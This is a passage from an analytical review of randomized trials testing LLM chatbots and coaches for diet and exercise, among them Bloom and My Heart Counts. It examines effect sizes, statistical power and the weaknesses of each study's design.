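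The results for diet varied by nutrient. People with counselling started an average of 27% away from their calorie goal and ended 23% away, while the plain group barely changed (22% and 21%). However, the counselling group moved further from its sugar goal. Li and colleagues made 18 comparisons between groups, covering calories and five nutrients, and one was statistically significant, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. Mood didn't clearly differ between the groups either.

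People with counselling kept using the chatbot about five days a week, while use in the group without counselling fell from 5.3 days a week to 4.4. The difference was significant, but the chatbot offered counselling every Friday, so some of the extra use may have been replies to that offer. All participants also received weekly vouchers, which probably kept some people logging meals who would otherwise have stopped.

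Li and colleagues' conclusion that these models can't effectively promote dietary adherence is too strong. With about 27 people per group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, and few diet apps are likely to have such a large effect. The trial also used a small version of Llama 3, chosen partly so that it could reply quickly on limited hardware. The counselling didn't use the food diary, so a user who asked for help with snacking got advice that didn't take into account what she had eaten. Several participants found the advice generic. The trial is a good reason not to trust preference tests, but it provides little evidence about a current LLM that can read the diary.

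### Bloom: better attitudes, no clear gain in steps

In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested an exercise app built at Stanford. Users make a weekly plan, get notifications and watch a garden grow on their phone's lock screen as they complete workouts. In the full version, an LLM coach called Beebo discusses the plan with them, changes it on request and writes the notifications. The comparison version has the plan, garden and notifications but no LLM. The researchers randomly assigned 26 people to the full version and 28 to the other for four weeks. All owned an Apple Watch, and most exercised little but were considering or preparing to do more.

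| Change over the study | With LLM | Without LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that their activity benefits their health (1–5) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with their activity (1–5) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Belief that exercise is enjoyable (1–5) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Confidence in their ability to exercise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Share active for 150 minutes a week | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |

The groups differed most clearly in what people thought of their activity. In interviews, people who had Beebo described the coach as gentle and supportive, and some said they had become more forgiving of missed workouts. The Beebo group also spent more than five times as long in the app as the other group. Jörke and colleagues chose not to test the survey results for statistical significance because they had many questions and few firm predictions.

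The watch data show a different pattern. Participants walked an average of 1,680 more steps a day during the study than in the three months before it, but the estimated increase was 692 steps smaller with the LLM than without it. The share of people reaching 150 minutes rose more in the LLM group, but that group had started lower. Neither measure establishes that the LLM changed how much people exercised.

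The 1,680-step increase isn't clear evidence for the app, either. Everyone had signed up for an exercise study, talked to researchers for an hour at the start and received at least $126. The study took place in May and June, when people may walk more anyway. A group without the app, like the people in PEARL who got no prompts, would have shown how much of the increase was due to Bloom.

Feeling better about one's activity could encourage or discourage further exercise. Jörke and colleagues cite theories that enjoyment and self-compassion help people keep exercising after the novelty wears off. Their data weakly support this: each week, the LLM group's daily step count improved by 229 relative to the comparison group's. At that rate, a gap of 692 steps would close in three weeks, though the weekly figure could also be due to chance. On the other hand, someone satisfied with a short walk may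 not take a longer one. One participant complained that the AI "kind of was talking me out of doing the work".

The LLM group also completed slightly more of its planned workouts (87%, compared with 83%). But people could ask Beebo to make their plan easier, so the completion rate isn't a good measure of how much they exercised.

### How much a trial of 54 people can miss

A statistically insignificant result can mean that a treatment does nothing or that the trial was too small to detect its effect. The confidence interval helps distinguish the two. For Bloom, the standard error of 432 steps gives a 95% interval from about 1,540 fewer steps a day with the LLM to 155 more. This is reasonable evidence against a large immediate gain, but it doesn't show that the LLM makes no difference, since the interval includes both a substantial loss and a small benefit.

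PEARL's learned prompts added about 200 steps a day compared with no prompts. If the LLM in Bloom had an effect that large, a study that small and noisy would find a significant difference only about 8% of the time, compared with 5% if the LLM had no effect. An 80% chance of detecting 200 steps would require about 2,000 people. Jörke and colleagues knew their study was too small to detect such an effect and chose to spend their time on long interviews instead.

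If supportive conversations help mainly by keeping people from giving up in the third month, a four-week trial will miss the benefit no matter how many people it enrols. A short trial can also overstate the lasting benefit if the effect fades. In HeartSteps, for example, the prompts had their largest effect at the start.

### Messages that people found more helpful

In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) randomly chose one of five systems to produce each day's exercise message. The result was clearer, but it concerned participants' opinions. The researchers asked participants, mostly university students, to write a short reflection each day before they got their message. Two of the systems sent fixed templates, such as "Many others in your group are meeting their walking goals". The other three used an LLM to write a message that drew on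 the reflection.

Participants rated the LLM messages between 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 for the templates. Letting an algorithm learn which type of message to send made no clear difference, with or without an LLM.

In interviews, nine participants explained that they disliked the templates because, after describing a difficult day, they expected a reply that acknowledged it. One who got a standard reply said, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." The LLM's advantage may therefore be smaller than the study suggests in apps that don't ask people to write anything. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, which analyses the same data, adds that the LLM messages were noticeably longer, so people may have been responding partly to length.

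Learning how a message was written can also change how helpful people rate it. The nine interviewees ranked ten messages they had received, learned how each had been written, and ranked them again. On average, messages from the LLM that had no access to past conversations dropped in the ranking, while templates chosen by the learning algorithm rose. One interviewee said they would trust a learning system more than "just normal AI".

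The study didn't measure steps or exercise, so a message rated 4 may have led to less walking than one rated 2. People rated each message when they got it, before they had much chance to act on it. The learning algorithm used these ratings as its reward, rather than steps as PEARL did, so it was learning to send messages people approve of.

The only longer-term measure was a questionnaire about motivation to exercise, which 28 people completed both before and after the study. Afterward, they felt less guilty about not exercising but agreed somewhat more that exercise is a waste of time. Neither change was significant after correction for the number of questions, and the second questionnaire came during final exams. Everyone had received messages from all five systems by then, so the answers couldn't be used to compare the systems' effects on motivation.

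### What the reviews found

*The role of Artificial Intelligence in interventions to reduce physical inactivity* (Harrison, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 randomized trials of AI-assisted programmes in high-income countries, with 3,282 participants in total. It found little evidence that chatbots make people more active, and some evidence that systems which select messages or goals increase step counts. It rated 12 of the trials at high risk of bias. None of the 17 used an LLM, and the main search ended in January 2025, before Bloom and PEARL were published. PEARL analysed more than twice as many people as the 17 trials enrolled in total.

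Other reviews are more favourable. Wang, Yang and colleagues pooled randomized trials in *The effect of chatbot-based exercise interventions on physical activity* and called chatbots promising, especially for moderate and vigorous activity, but wanted larger trials with longer follow-up. Fu (2026) covered 43 studies of AI and health behaviour, only 14 of them randomized. The benefits were mainly in physical activity, smoking, stress and diet, and findings on long-term effects were inconsistent. People in PEARL and Bloom walked more whichever version they got, so a review that includes studies without random assignment will tend to be more positive.

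A trial's comparison group limits what the trial can test. *Supplementary Information C*, which summarizes the 17 trials one by one, describes an app called SELFBACK that tailored exercise advice to people with neck or back pain. Researchers compared it with usual care and with a website that had much the same content but no tailoring. Comparing the app with usual care alone couldn't have tested the effect of tailoring. After six months, the app group's odds of reporting more exercise were about half the website group's (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.22 to 0.97). This is only weak evidence that tailoring backfired, because the upper limit is close to 1 and the researchers made several such comparisons.

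In a four-week trial of 45 cancer survivors, those who could ask a smart speaker for coaching gained 3,569 more steps a day than those who got a publication about exercise. That is about 17 times the gain over no prompts that PEARL found at two months. The confidence interval runs from 1,483 to 5,655 steps, so the coaching probably helped, and people recovering from cancer may have had more room to improve. But the size of the gain deserves caution, because only a very large difference can be statistically significant in a trial this small, so significant results from small trials tend to be overestimates.

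### My Heart Counts has not reported yet

Researchers at Stanford and Imperial College London are running a larger test of coaching messages written by an LLM. *Design and Rationale of the My Heart Counts Cardiovascular Health Study*, by Schmiedmayer, Johnson and colleagues, describes a study that will follow 15,000 adults in the United States and Britain through an app and includes a randomized trial of coaching. Participants get a daily message from an LLM for one week and a generic reminder to reach 7,000 steps for another, in random order. The LLM adapts its message to how ready the person is to change.

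The evidence for the LLM so far consists of opinions. The team's earlier work found a strong preference for the LLM's prompts over those written by human experts. Stanford University (2026) suggests that such a system could bring coaching to people who can't get it from a professional, if the results hold up at scale.

The team wants 1,000 people for the coaching trial, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 500 steps a day. But because each person tries both kinds of message, about 230 people with complete data would be enough under the team's assumptions. If 800 of the 1,000 complete both weeks, the trial could detect a difference of about 270 steps a day.

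Participants received each kind of message for only one week, so a gain could come from novelty. A walking habit formed in the LLM week could also carry over into the reminder week and hide part of the LLM's effect. The trial has no week without messages, so it can show whether the LLM's messages work better than a plain reminder but not whether the reminder itself works.

Recruitment for the main study began in March 2026. A separate 50-person pilot (NCT06880315) has the same two-week design. In an entry last updated in January, Tundra Space's *LLM-Generated Coaching Prompts* lists the pilot as not yet recruiting, with completion planned for 1 December 2026. No results from either trial appear to have been published.
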